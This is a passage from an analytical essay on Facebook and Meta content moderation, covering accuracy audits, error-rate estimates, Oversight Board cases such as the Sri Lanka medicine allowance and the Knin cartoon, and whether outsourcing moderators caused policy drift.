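The assumption about appeals matters most. Moderators could dispute an error and get "the point back", and they had reason to dispute nearly everything because one or two points separated a good week from a bad one. Clifford Jeudy, who moderated for Cognizant in Tampa, told Barrett that he got an estimated two-thirds of his errors overturned. If our 95 percent moderator could do the same, she would miss the target in about 6 percent of weeks instead of 52 percent. Appealing would help her score more than raising her long-run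 accuracy to 98 percent.

Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a subject matter expert to approve them before they went to the auditor. Moderators who had lost too many points sometimes appealed to Facebook, but Cognizant fired some of them before Facebook got through its backlog of appeals.

Others pressured the auditors, which was against the rules, but two former auditors said it happened regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, said moderators tried to intimidate him in the parking lot five or six times in a year, and that he started bringing a gun to work. Debrynna Garrett, a former police officer who was suing Cognizant and Facebook, told Barrett that disputes in Tampa led to loud arguments and occasionally a fist fight.

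A safer way to protect a score was to guess what the auditor would say. A moderator who thought her site was misreading a rule lost points by applying it correctly, and she could lose her job if she kept doing it. It made more sense to learn the auditors' habits and copy them, including their mistakes. It is unclear how many moderators did this, but those who did would have made a shared misreading more common and harder to detect.

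### Other estimates of Facebook's errors

Several other figures suggest that Facebook made more mistakes than the Phoenix score implied. They count different things.

| Figure | Errors | Out of what | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix accuracy score, early 2019 | About 8% | Audited decisions at one site, including wrong reasons | Cognizant's auditors, with some checks by Facebook |
| ProPublica's test, 2017 | 45% (22 of 49) | Disputed decisions that readers sent in, mostly about hate speech | Facebook |
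| Mark Zuckerberg's statement, 2018 | Over 10% | Review teams' decisions, "depending on the type of content" | Not stated |
| Meta's estimate for December 2024 | 10–20% | Removals, apart from those in large spam attacks | Meta |

ProPublica's figure is the highest because its readers sent in decisions they already thought were wrong. Leaving out the eight posts that Facebook had not judged or could not assess raises the rate to 54 percent, but that rate is no better a guide to ordinary decisions.

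Zuckerberg made his statement in a long note about content policy, which a file from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) reproduces in full. Barrett applied Zuckerberg's 10 percent to three million posts a day and got 300,000 mistakes. But Zuckerberg wrote that his teams reviewed more than two million items a day, which would mean at least 200,000 mistakes. His wording also doesn't make clear whether 10 percent was the average or only the rate for difficult subjects such as hate speech.

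Zuckerberg did not explain how Facebook arrived at the figure. If it came from the vendors' audits, it is the same kind of evidence as the Phoenix score and doesn't independently confirm it. He added that the vast majority of mistakes came from misapplying the policies' nuances, and few from disagreement about what the policies should be. Audits that measure agreement would tend to give that impression whether or not it was true, because they record no mistake when a moderator correctly applies a bad rule.

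Meta's later estimate covers only removals. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. According to Platformer, Zuckerberg had justified cutting back automatic scanning in January 2025 by saying that the filters made too many mistakes. Meta therefore had less reason than usual to play down wrongful removals.

Moderators can have a much higher error rate on removals than on all their decisions. Suppose they review 1,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules. They remove 170 of those 200 and miss the other 30. They also remove 30 harmless posts. That is 60 errors in 1,000 decisions, or 94 percent accuracy, but 30 of their 200 removals were wrong, or 15 percent. These made-up numbers would fit both the Phoenix score and Meta's estimate, so the two figures don't show that moderation got worse between 2019 and 2024.

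For this reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed. In the example, both happen to be 85 percent. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little, and it can be very misleading when violations are rare. If only 8 percent of the posts in a queue break the rules, a moderator who approves everything without looking will score 92 percent.

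Meta began publishing precision in late 2025. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives it as more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. Meta instead emphasized that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people posted during the quarter, a figure it repeated in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Both figures can be true of the same mistakes, since most posts never come close to breaking a rule, but neither accounts for harmful posts that stayed up.

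The new measurement is more reliable than the Phoenix audit in one respect. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree. This should catch careless labels, but not a misreading that all three share. The labelers judge each item by Meta's policies as written.

### What a test of fidelity would need

Facebook could reasonably have answered that agreement was the only thing it could measure at this volume. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a language model for labeling content, explains that a platform's policy specialists can consider its broader priorities but are too slow to handle more than a tiny fraction of decisions. Frontline reviewers and machine learning models make the rest. The models cannot use discretion, and platforms largely forbid the reviewers to use it. It would be unfair to mark down a reviewer because a rule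 she followed correctly had a bad result.

Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, reported that Facebook's outside advisers also found the accuracy audit well designed, "if executed as described". Facebook had chosen these experts in statistics, criminology and related fields to assess its public figures on moderation. They had not inspected the underlying data, so they could not say whether Facebook carried out the audit as described. They also recommended that Facebook publish its accuracy rates.

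Facebook replied in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules, which makes it difficult to define an accurate decision. Any measure faces this difficulty, and a test of fidelity would perhaps face it more often, because people disagree about purposes as well as wording.

These are good arguments for using agreement to score individual moderators, but they are weaker as a reason not to measure fidelity at all, because a company can check whether a policy works without grading thousands of people every week. Suppose Facebook sampled 500 decisions a month and had three specialists each spend 15 minutes on every decision. That would take 375 hours a month, the work of a little more than two full-time employees. If one decision in ten defeated the policy's purpose, the sample would estimate that rate to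 within about three percentage points.

The specialists would need a written statement of the purpose and enough context to understand what a post meant to the people who saw it. They should decide what the purpose requires before they see the detailed rule or the moderator's decision. Ideally, they would not have learned the policy from the same trainers as the moderators. When their answer differed from the moderator's, someone would check whether the moderator had followed the guidance. If the moderator had, the policy team would have to review the rule. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says the company's audits can also identify gaps in its policies. But an auditor who starts from the rule is less likely to notice that it gives a bad result.

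The sample would also have to include posts that stayed up. Wei and colleagues point out that finding missed violations by random sampling is very expensive, because most posts are harmless. They recommend using software to sort posts by how likely they are to break the rules, sampling more heavily from the likely groups, and then weighting the results to represent the whole platform. To measure fidelity, Facebook could similarly sample more posts from areas where it had recently changed a rule or relied on an unpublished exception.

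The advisory group had suggested another outside check: comparing reviewers' decisions with users' interpretations of the Community Standards. Facebook declined because users often did not know or understand the Standards, and because few of the posts they reported broke them. Users' interpretations would indeed be a poor standard for judging accuracy, but if most users in a country read a rule differently from moderators, the policy team would at least have a reason to look into it.

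Even a good monthly sample would probably have missed the lost Öcalan exception, because posts about one man's prison conditions must be a tiny share of what moderators review. Facebook would have had a better chance of catching it with a separate sample of removed posts that mentioned people on its banned list, if the specialists had asked whether each removal helped to prevent real-world harm.

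## Who may depart from the letter of a rule

When applying a rule would defeat its purpose, only Meta's own specialists may set the rule aside, under what the company calls the "spirit of the policy" allowance. A moderator who notices the problem cannot make that decision.

Under the allowance, Meta can depart from a strict reading of its rules when a policy's stated rationale and the company's values require a different outcome. A narrow allowance covers a single post, while a scaled allowance covers a category of posts, such as appeals for a certain kind of aid. Meta also uses the allowance, despite its name, to remove posts that it thinks no rule prohibits.

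The Oversight Board explained in *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage* that only Meta's internal teams, not moderators doing at-scale review, can issue an allowance. Once these specialists issue a scaled allowance, moderators apply it to every post that fits its conditions, much as they would any other rule. Escalation therefore divides discretion as well as work, because specialists may consider what a rule is for, while a moderator with the same doubt can only follow the rule or escalate the post.

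### Medicine for Sri Lanka

In April 2022 a medical trade union in Sri Lanka posted a picture on Facebook with a "donate" button and a caption inviting people to give drugs and medical products. The country normally imported 85 percent of its medical supplies but had run out of foreign currency to pay for them. Doctors reported that hospitals were running out of medicine.

Meta's rules prohibited the post. The Oversight Board explained in *Sri Lanka Pharmaceuticals* (2023) that users could not donate or ask for prescription drugs unless they were discussing the affordability, accessibility or efficacy of drugs in a medical context. Meta's internal guidance illustrated accessibility with advice about which pharmacy to visit for an allergy drug, and affordability with "$5 off prescription". The Board agreed that the union's appeal did not fit these examples, although an ordinary reader might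 think that a national shortage was a matter of accessibility.

The rule's stated purpose was to encourage safety and deter potentially harmful activities. Removing requests for drugs usually serves that purpose, because people could use such requests to get drugs without a prescription. In Sri Lanka that spring, people were more likely to come to harm from having no medicine at all. The World Health Organization warns, however, that donated drugs may be out of date or in poor condition, and that checking them can burden a country already in crisis. The union reduced these risks by asking donors for an invoice, a letter from the recipient and a scan of the drugs' label. An exception for all requests of this kind would also cover people who asked for none of these.

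A Meta team monitoring the crisis found the post, which no user had reported, and it went through two rounds of escalation before reaching the content policy team. On April 27 Meta issued a two-week allowance for posts donating or asking for drugs in Sri Lanka. The company renewed it several times and ended it on November 10, after new aid and credit had eased the shortage. A post that a moderator had to remove on April 26 could therefore stay up the next day. When announcing the case, the Oversight Board noted that the usual rules return once an exception expires, so the same post could still come down if somebody reported it in mid-November.

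The short terms were a sensible precaution because someone had to decide regularly whether to keep the allowance, which made it less likely to become outdated unnoticed. Meta was less careful about where the allowance applied. It told the Board that the allowance covered only the Sri Lankan market but might include Sinhala posts from abroad because of how the company routes posts. It did not mention posts from abroad in Tamil, the country's other official language. A request from someone in London for antibiotics to send home may therefore have stayed up if it was in Sinhala but been removed if it was in Tamil. The Board warned Meta about inadvertent discrimination of this kind, though nobody established that it had happened.

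Meta had issued similar allowances for medicine or oxygen in eight other countries. They lasted from two weeks in Nepal to nine months in Lebanon, and the one for Ukraine was still in effect. The Board suggested that when specialists keep making the same exception, Meta should consider writing it into the policy so that moderators could apply it without waiting for anyone. Meta's protocol for later crises lists the medicine allowance as an option, but specialists apparently still have to invoke it.

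### What Meta agreed to publish

The Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, but objected that users had no way of knowing the allowance existed. It called secret, discretionary exemptions incompatible with Meta's human rights responsibilities. It also found no clear criteria for issuing or ending an allowance. Meta had told the Board that the criteria varied by policy and context.

The Board made four recommendations, which the company answered in Meta's *Donation of Pharmaceutical Drugs to Sri Lanka*:

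| Recommendation | Meta's answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Explain the allowance in the Community Standards | Accepted |
| Tell users when the allowance protects a post they reported | Refused |
| Publish criteria, examples and a list of all scaled allowances from the past three years | Promised a description and examples, but no full list |
| Publish the number of allowances, with regions and languages | Promised the number of scaled allowances, but not the regions or languages |

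Meta said a full list might raise privacy concerns, since allowances often involve individuals or crises. That reason makes sense for a decision about one person's post, but the Board had asked only for a list of scaled allowances. An entry like "medicine donations, Lebanon, nine months" seems unlikely to harm anyone's privacy.

Meta already publishes more about a similar power, its newsworthiness allowance, which permits rule-breaking posts when seeing them is in the public interest. *Our approach to newsworthy content* lists the factors Meta considers, gives examples and reports 44 decisions in the year to June 2025, six of them scaled.

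Meta had promised both the public explanation and the number of scaled allowances by the end of 2023. The explanation was still unfinished when the Board decided the child marriage case, about a video posted in January 2024. Meta reported in an appendix to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), published in March 2026, that it was still considering how best to share the figures, and it put off its next update until the third quarter of that year.

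### The cartoon that about 40 reviews left up

In December 2021 a Facebook page describing itself as a Croatian news portal posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" in which the rats had overrun the Croatian city of Knin instead of Hamelin. A piper from the village of Čavoglave herded them into a tractor, they disappeared forever, and everyone lived happily ever after. The video never mentioned Serbs. But in 1995 Croatian forces retook Knin in an operation that reportedly displaced and killed ethnic Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, and a well-known anti-Serb song has Čavoglave in its title.

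Users reported the video 397 times. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022), human reviewers assessed it about 40 times, mostly on appeal. The reviewers all spoke Croatian and found no violation, and none of them escalated the video. After a certain number of these decisions, software began rejecting new reports automatically, so the repeated mistakes became harder to correct.

The hate speech policy prohibited comparing an ethnic group to animals that people regard as inferior, and the internal guidance mentioned vermin. The Oversight Board inferred that the reviewers thought the comparison had to be explicit. The inference is plausible, though there is no sign that anyone asked them. The Board also reported that Meta told reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent so that their decisions would be consistent, which they were in this case.

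Meta's specialists read the rule two ways. In January 2022, after the Board had picked the case, the content policy team decided that the video violated the spirit of the policy but not its letter, and removed it. Later, while drafting an explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had violated the letter after all and that every earlier review had been wrong. The Board agreed with the second reading.

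Calling the earlier reviews mistakes was rather unfair, since Meta's own specialists had at first read the letter of the rule the same way. If the people who write the policy could study one video and conclude that the wording did not cover it, a moderator with a queue to clear could easily do the same. An audit based on agreement would probably have marked all 40 decisions correct. This may not have been policy drift, because nothing shows that moderators had ever read the rule more broadly.

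The child marriage case followed a similar course. An Iranian beautician posted a video of herself preparing a 14-year-old girl for her wedding, and it received about 10.9 million views. Reviewers repeatedly left it up. An outside organization in Meta's Trusted Partners program then escalated it, and specialists removed it under the spirit of the policy on human exploitation. The Oversight Board agreed with the removal but thought the video had broken a written rule against "facilitating" forced marriage. The internal guidance had defined facilitation as little more than transporting or harboring victims.

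In both cases, the specialists invoked the spirit of a policy because Meta had read its public wording too narrowly. The Board wants Meta to use this allowance to remove posts only in exceptional cases, since users cannot follow an unwritten rule. It preferred to fix the guidance, and after the cartoon case it recommended telling moderators that implicit references to a group count if people would reasonably understand them. Moderators would then have to judge what is reasonable, which would give them some of the discretion Meta had kept from them.

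### When specialists decide

In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta about a drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a kind of rap in which performers often boast of violence, and the track's lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017. Meta's specialists removed a 21-second clip of it from Instagram as a veiled threat. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *UK drill music* (2022) because Meta did not have enough evidence of a credible threat.

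Only specialists at Meta may decide whether a post contains a veiled threat. Meta gave the Board a list of about 40 rules that it reserves for them. To find a veiled threat, they need a primary signal, such as a reference to past violence, and a secondary signal that the reference could be threatening, which the police can supply. In this case, the police supplied the secondary signal for a track they had reported, so the specialists needed to know enough about drill to question the police's assessment. The specialists took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts translated them as "gun" and "shot". The correct translations make the lyrics sound more violent, so these errors don't explain the wrongful removal, but they suggest that the specialists didn't understand the genre very well.

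The police could reach the specialists with one email, while 397 user reports about the cartoon never reached them. There are good reasons to give the police a fast route when they fear a killing, but it also gives their view of a subject extra weight. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the Metropolitan Police asked platforms to review or remove music 286 times, and every request concerned drill, which is particularly popular among young Black people. Platforms removed content in 255 cases. These figures are a good reason to check for bias, though they do not show that the requests were unjustified. The Board recommended that Meta regularly check all government requests for bias, and in March 2026 Meta was still assessing whether it could.

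Users could not normally appeal a specialist's decision. Meta sends appeals to at-scale reviewers, who lack the specialists' information and might wrongly reverse them. An appeal to the Board required a reference number that Meta issued only after an internal appeal, so users could not go there either. (In 2023 Meta opened a route to the Board for some of these decisions.)

In the drill case, an appeal went through because of human error, and an at-scale reviewer restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second request from the police, specialists took it down again. The Board eventually agreed with the reviewer, but this is weak evidence that the reviewer had better judgment than the specialists, because someone who is not allowed to look for veiled threats is unlikely to find one.

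A specialist's mistake can also do more damage than a moderator's. Meta removed 52 other posts containing the Chinx (OS) track, and its software removed matching clips another 112 times. Chinx (OS) also lost his account, which Meta later deleted permanently.

### The marijuana post

A moderator complained to BuzzFeed News in 2019 about posts in which a user was clearly selling marijuana but did not say it was for sale. Under the written guidelines, moderators had to leave these posts up. Then they would get an update with instructions to follow the "spirit of the policy" and delete such posts. The moderator said this was why nobody could reconcile the spirit of the policy with its wording.

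Such an update is fine if it works like the Sri Lanka allowance, where specialists who notice that a rule misses obvious drug sales describe the posts in question and tell moderators to delete them. But if an update appeals to the spirit of the policy without saying which posts it covers, moderators cannot tell how far to take it. Suppose another user then posts a picture of pills with the words "message me". The written rule allows the post because the user has not mentioned a sale, but by the reasoning behind the update, moderators should delete it. The complaint does not make clear which kind of update Facebook had sent.

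The moderator's score depends on whether the auditor follows the letter of the rule, which makes deleting the pill post an error, or its spirit, which makes leaving it up an error. Suppose she agrees with the auditors on 98 percent of ordinary posts, and each weekly sample of 55 includes one post like this. She has an even chance of guessing the auditor's decision on that post, and thinking harder about how to keep drug sales off Facebook would not improve her odds. She would miss a 95 percent target in about 19 percent of weeks, compared with about 10 percent if every post were ordinary.

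### Should moderators have more discretion?

The counterterrorism expert Brian Fishman suggested leaving more decisions to moderators because they may understand local culture and politics better. The cartoon supports his argument. Comments on the video show that viewers understood the reference, and many of the Croatian-speaking reviewers probably did too. If Meta had let them act on what the video obviously meant, one of them might have removed it weeks before any specialist saw it. The specialists looked at it only because a user had appealed to the Board.

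But people who know a conflict well often have strong opinions about it. A Croatian moderator who saw the 1995 operation as a liberation might have called the video harmless satire, while another moderator might have removed anything that celebrated the operation.

Moderator discretion would also have made decisions in Sri Lanka less consistent. Before issuing its allowance, Meta considered news coverage, economic analysis and statements from medical authorities. If thousands of moderators had each decided whether the shortage was serious enough, two hospitals could have posted the same appeal and got different answers.

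Users could exploit these differences. Suppose that, under a looser standard, one moderator in ten would remove a certain political cartoon. The cartoon would have a 90 percent chance of surviving one review, but only about a 1.5 percent chance (0.9 to the 40th power) of surviving 40 independent reviews. Repeated review would have worked well against the Knin video, but it would also let an organized group remove almost any controversial post by reporting it often enough. A strict rule offers some protection because most moderators will give the same answer each time. Drug dealers could also exploit discretion, for example by describing a sale as a donation.

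A safer change would be to let moderators point out a conflict between a rule and its purpose without resolving it themselves. In principle they already can, since Meta encourages them to escalate when in doubt. Meta also encourages them to escalate "trending" content, but the Oversight Board found that Meta gave them no clear threshold for doing so. The Board called the failure to escalate the cartoon a systemic breakdown.

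Telling moderators to escalate "when in doubt" may be the wrong instruction, because a moderator can be sure that the rules permit a hateful video and still doubt that the rules make sense. Meta could instead tell moderators to escalate any post where following the rule seems to defeat its stated purpose. It could also count reasonable escalations as correct in the accuracy score, since moderators would otherwise still have reason to keep quiet.

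If moderators escalated one in every 1,000 of the three million items flagged each day in 2020, specialists would receive about 3,000 a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, a day's work for about 94 people. This would be expensive, but Facebook already had 15,000 reviewers. The specialists would still make mistakes, as they did with the drill clip, so users would need a way to appeal to someone else with the same information.

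## Whether outsourcing caused the drift

If outsourcing caused the drift, there would have been less of it had Facebook hired the same people itself and given them the same rules, training and number of posts. This is hard to check, because most of the moderators described so far worked for vendors and Facebook seems to have employed few people directly to do the same work. Sarah T. Roberts, Facebook and Tarleton Gillespie have each explained why moderation goes wrong, and their explanations imply different answers about whether outsourcing caused the drift.

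### Three explanations

Roberts blames the way the companies divided the work. She told BuzzFeed News that the moderators' confusion came from a system that was "fractured and stratified", both within the organization and across countries. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Moderators are the first to learn how a rule works in practice, but only the policy staff can change it. A policy therefore stays close to its purpose only if knowledge moves in both directions.
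2. Outsourcing separates moderators from policy staff by employer, place and status.
3. Each separation blocks knowledge. Vendors' managers have a contract to protect, people in distant offices may not know the local politics, and low-status workers are easy to ignore.
4. Other industries had already had this trouble with outsourcing, so the technology companies could have foreseen it.

The last step is about blame rather than causes. Roberts compared the platforms to clothing companies, which can say, after a factory collapses in Bangladesh, that they did not know it made their clothes. She added that she had no evidence that social media companies had deliberately set up such a structure. Her later remark to Barrett about plausible deniability was less cautious.

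In a New Yorker interview quoted in Memex's *The soft underbelly of social media*, she also said that call centers had already shown the problems of cultural, linguistic and political distance. A moderator may have to judge material from one part of the world that is meant for another and has nothing to do with their own daily life.

Facebook's explanation is the volume of posts. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that people post billions of items a day and that reviewing content on a global scale is complex. When Barrett asked Monika Bickert about the company's error rate, she admitted that Facebook had enforcement problems and said he would hear the same across the industry.

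This argument assumes only that any group of reviewers will get some decisions wrong and that a small share of a huge number is still large. Both assumptions are true, but they do not explain why so many mistakes would go in the same direction, as they do in drift.

Scale can still lead to drift indirectly. Suppose Facebook had hired all 15,000 moderators itself and given each manager 15 people to supervise. It would have needed 1,000 team leaders, about 67 managers above them and about five more above those. A moderator's question would have passed through three Facebook employees before reaching anyone who worked on policy, and any of them could have misunderstood it, answered it wrongly or decided not to pass it on.

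Gillespie, who wrote *Custodians of the Internet*, a book about platform moderation, gave BuzzFeed News two explanations. One was that Facebook grew so fast that it focused on hiring moderators and only later worked out how to send them clear guidance. If rapid growth was the whole cause, the problem should have faded as the company matured.

His other explanation, that users keep surprising a company whose leaders were never clear about its policies, is more fundamental. Moderators have to decide some questions before the policy team has considered them, so they make part of the policy as they apply it. On this view, better communication helps only once somebody has worked out an answer.

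Barrett recounts a 2013 episode that fits this account. Moderators had left up pages that joked about raping women. When feminists protested, Facebook first insisted that the pages did not break its hate speech rules, then announced that they did. Perhaps the company had never worked out how its rules applied to such jokes. Or it may have known, and changed its position because large advertisers were threatening to leave.

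The three explanations differ most clearly in what they would lead us to expect if Facebook had brought the work in-house:

| Explanation | Why practice departs from purpose | Expected effect of hiring moderators directly |
|---|---|---|
| Divided workforce (Roberts) | Knowledge stops where employer, place or status changes | Much less drift |
| Scale (Facebook) | There are too many decisions to get them all right | Little change |
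| Unsettled policy (Gillespie) | New cases have no answer until somebody decides them | Less drift only if the company decides faster |

### What Roberts found at MegaTech

Roberts's evidence comes mainly from long interviews with moderators. For her doctoral dissertation, *Behind the Screen* (2014), she used interviews from June 2012 to January 2013 at several kinds of company, including a digital news firm and a small moderation business with staff around the world. She gave the moderators and their employers false names because several moderators were breaking confidentiality agreements by talking to her. Most of the moderators were in Western countries and spoke English, which she acknowledged as a gap. For her later book of the same title, she also interviewed moderators in the Philippines and executives of American contracting firms, according to Jacobin's *The Internet’s Invisible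 Cleanup Crew*.

The most useful interviews for telling the explanations apart are with three moderators at MegaTech, her name for a large Silicon Valley company whose users upload video. They were recent college graduates who worked on the main campus, but outside firms employed them by the hour for one year. They then had to leave for three months before they could return for at most one more year. Contractors wore red badges instead of the white ones permanent employees wore, and they could not use the climbing wall in the lobby because the company's insurance did not cover them.

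MegaTech's permanent policy staff, known as SecPol, wrote the internal rules and met the moderators about once a week. Cognizant's moderators in Phoenix had nothing like this. One MegaTech moderator, whom Roberts calls Max Breen, repeatedly objected to a rule that did not count blackface as hate speech by default. SecPol always heard him out but never changed the rule. Josh Santos, who joined later, said SecPol kept telling the contractors that they had as much say over policy as the permanent staff, which he called "not true at all".

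Santos's main example was violent video. MegaTech left up footage of killings in Syria to help people there draw attention to the war, but it removed very similar footage from Mexico's drug war. When Santos and a colleague complained, they were told that the Mexican war was not newsworthy enough. Santos thought the real reason was that one member of SecPol cared passionately about the Middle East. Caitlyn Brooks, who had been in the job for three months, applied the same distinction without knowing the reason.

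At MegaTech, the moderators' knowledge regularly reached the policy staff, so distance was not the problem. The moderators had no power over how the policy staff used that knowledge. This supports Roberts's point about status, but it does not show that low status causes policy drift. SecPol heard the objection about Mexico and kept its rule, so the people with authority over the policy made a decision, even if it was a bad one.

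Low status did not block every change. Santos found the procedure for reporting suicidal messages to the authorities too cumbersome, so he introduced a quicker one, and many more of his colleagues began to report such messages. He said the authorities believed that these reports had prevented nine suicides, out of about 800 videos. His change made the work easier without challenging any of SecPol's rules, which may be why it succeeded.

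Less information seems to have come back to the moderators. Breen said that moderators who reported suicide threats or child abuse never learned what happened next, and he told the company in his exit interview that it should tell them. By Santos's time, they heard back only when the outcome was good. Moderators who never hear about bad outcomes cannot learn which kinds of report come too late.

Because of the one-year contracts, MegaTech also kept losing experienced moderators. Santos thought he had done his best work after four or five months, once he knew the rules thoroughly, so a contractor would spend at least a third of the year learning them. He thought people then slowed down, partly from seeing so many difficult cases and partly because they had no future at the company. MegaTech justified the limit by saying that nobody should do such disturbing work for longer. That is a reasonable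 concern, but the limit meant that the people who best understood the hard cases soon left.

This evidence comes from three people at one company, none of whom worked for Facebook. Breen had also recommended Santos for the job. No permanent employees did the same first-line work, so Roberts could not compare them with contractors. SecPol might have politely ignored a junior permanent employee too.

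### Cases that separate the explanations

If cultural distance were the main cause, American moderators should have had much less trouble with American posts. Cognizant's staff in Phoenix lived in the same country as the users arguing about XXXTentacion, John McCain and Burt Reynolds, and didn't need to be told who these people were. They still had to work with missing definitions and late instructions. Roberts studied a vendor in Iowa that used the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India", but moderators there would still have needed a definition of "premature death".

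Cultural distance clearly matters in other cases, such as Myanmar, but Facebook's failure there was at least partly due to having too few moderators. Facebook came to have 23 million users in the country, but during the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, no more than a few Burmese-speaking moderators reviewed posts, and they worked abroad. The same number of Burmese-speaking Facebook employees would have been just as overwhelmed, and Facebook could have asked its vendors to hire more people, as it later did.

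The Accenture team inside Facebook's Austin offices is a better test, because it was close to Facebook's staff in every way except its employer. The team reviewed decisions by moderators and by software, looking for inconsistencies that might mean Facebook should clarify or change a rule. Its members were the best placed of anyone at a vendor to tell headquarters how its rules were working. Yet one of them described "a communication bottleneck going both directions".

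The Austin evidence and MegaTech together suggest that putting contractors and employees in the same building does not solve the problem. But the Austin evidence is one anonymous worker's complaint, which is not enough to conclude that the employer is what matters. It is also unclear whether Facebook's own employees found the policy team easier to work with. Some evidently did not, since the exception for Abdullah Öcalan's prison conditions never reached the whole policy team.

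Roberts's explanation is weakest for mistakes that began at headquarters, because no vendor helped make them. The table sorts the main cases by where the gap between policy and practice began and gives a judgment of what direct employment would have changed.

| Case | Where the gap began | Would hiring moderators directly have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exception for Öcalan's prison conditions | Headquarters | It would not have prevented the loss, but somebody might have noticed sooner |
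| Instruction to leave up posts supporting a banned group in Myanmar | Headquarters | Probably only by exposing the contradiction sooner |
| No definition of "premature death" | Headquarters, though Cognizant was slow to ask | Perhaps a little |
| Four-day delay over the Burt Reynolds picture | Between headquarters and the vendors | Probably |
| Dented skin as the test for pictures of choking | Vendor site | Perhaps, though a team leader at Facebook could have invented it too |
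| Approving posts that nobody could read | Vendor site, according to one moderator | Probably, if the cause was a vendor's targets |

Outsourcing explains how long these episodes lasted better than why they began. Facebook could lose an exception or contradict itself without Cognizant's involvement. But the moderators, who were the people most likely to notice, could not contact Facebook, had managers who discouraged questions, and usually left after about a year.

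Turnover alone could have removed most of the moderators who remembered the Öcalan exception. If half the moderators had left every year, only one in eight of those working in 2018, when Facebook lost the exception, would still have been there three years later. A stable workforce would have kept more people who knew that such posts used to be allowed. Direct employment might have produced a stable workforce, but only if Facebook had also improved the pay and made the work more bearable. Moderators hired directly on one-year contracts could have left just as quickly.

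Gillespie's explanation best fits the cases where the policy staff themselves did not know the answer. "Premature death" had no definition to pass on, and Meta's specialists read the rule on dehumanizing comparisons in two ways when they studied the Croatian cartoon. It fits less well with the Öcalan exception, which was clear and written down but then misplaced. It also does little to explain the delay over Burt Reynolds, because Facebook had already announced its decision to the press.

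Facebook's rule on white nationalism shows why it matters to separate bad policy from drift. In 2018 Motherboard published training documents in which Facebook banned support for white supremacy but let users praise white nationalism and separatism "as an ideology". Civil rights groups had long argued that all three stood for the same thing, and Facebook dropped the distinction under pressure from them in March 2019. Its policy staff had made the distinction on purpose, because they thought nationalism and separatism could be a legitimate part of people's identity, so neither outsourcing nor miscommunication caused the rule. Barrett treats such high-level decisions as a separate subject, and writes that executives would presumably have made them regardless of who employed the moderators.

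### The case for ending outsourcing

Barrett's 2020 study for New York University is the most developed argument that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter should employ their own moderators. He blames outsourcing for too little attention to countries at risk of violence, poor medical care for moderators, and chaotic workplaces where nobody could judge posts carefully. He does not think outsourcing is always harmful, nor does he claim that it causes the psychological damage of watching violent videos, which direct employees could also suffer. He recommended that the companies gradually hire moderators with proper salaries and benefits, double their number, and appoint a senior official to oversee all content decisions.

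Arun Chandra, who managed the vendors for Facebook, defended outsourcing. He said big companies often outsource work outside their core expertise, such as back-office finance work. Vendors could supply people who spoke dozens of languages and worked around the clock, and could reassign them quickly in a crisis. When political unrest in Hong Kong and Iran led to more reports of hate speech and misinformation, for example, vendors moved staff to handle them.

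Barrett replied that Facebook could have the same global coverage with its own employees, based wherever they were needed. This seems right for languages and time zones. Flexibility is harder to keep, because a company that hires 500 people for a crisis has to find something for them to do afterwards. But Facebook's total need for moderators had been rising for a decade, so it could probably have moved most of its own staff from one crisis to the next.

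Facebook could also have afforded to employ its moderators directly. If 30,000 moderators around the world had cost an average of $60,000 each, including benefits and office space, the total would have been $1.8 billion a year, or about 10 percent of Facebook's 2019 profit of $18.5 billion. Facebook was already paying part of that amount to vendors.

It is unclear whether employing moderators directly would have made their decisions more accurate. Facebook would not let Barrett visit its moderation sites or interview current moderators, so he relied on former ones, several of whom were suing or considering it. Their accounts are good evidence that the vendor sites were bad places to make careful decisions. But they had not done the job as direct employees, so they could not say how much would have changed if they had.

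Valera Zaicev, the Dublin moderator who moved from Facebook's building to his employer's, came closest to making the comparison. But a vendor employed him in both places, so his move is better evidence about the effect of contact with Facebook's staff than about the effect of who employed him. The rise in his daily target also cut his time per post from almost seven minutes to less than a minute and a half, assuming an eight-hour shift.

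The pandemic allowed another comparison between employees and outsourced moderators. When vendors sent their moderators home in March 2020, Facebook gave some of the most sensitive posts, such as those about suicide and terrorism, to its full-time employees. Barrett thought Facebook should treat this as a pilot project for employing all its moderators directly. However, he gave no figures on the employees' accuracy, and they were doing unfamiliar work in an emergency. Even good results would have been hard to apply to 15,000 ordinary moderators.

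Barrett's recommendations would probably have helped whatever the cause of the drift, because they would have given moderators more time, better care and a manager with real authority. But if Facebook had adopted all of them and drift had declined, nobody could have known how much of the improvement came from ending outsourcing, because doubling the number of moderators would also have doubled the time available for each post.

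Facebook could have run a cleaner test by picking half the moderators at one vendor site at random and hiring them directly. Both groups would have kept the same posts, targets and training, but the new employees would have had direct contact with the policy team. After six months, specialists could have checked whether each group's decisions served the policy's purpose, without knowing which group had made them. If employees got 8 percent wrong and vendor staff 10 percent, checking about 3,200 decisions from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That assumes mistakes are independent, so a real test would need somewhat more decisions. In a second trial, Facebook could have given some vendor staff the same direct contact without hiring them, to see whether employment made any difference of its own.

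### What happened in 2026

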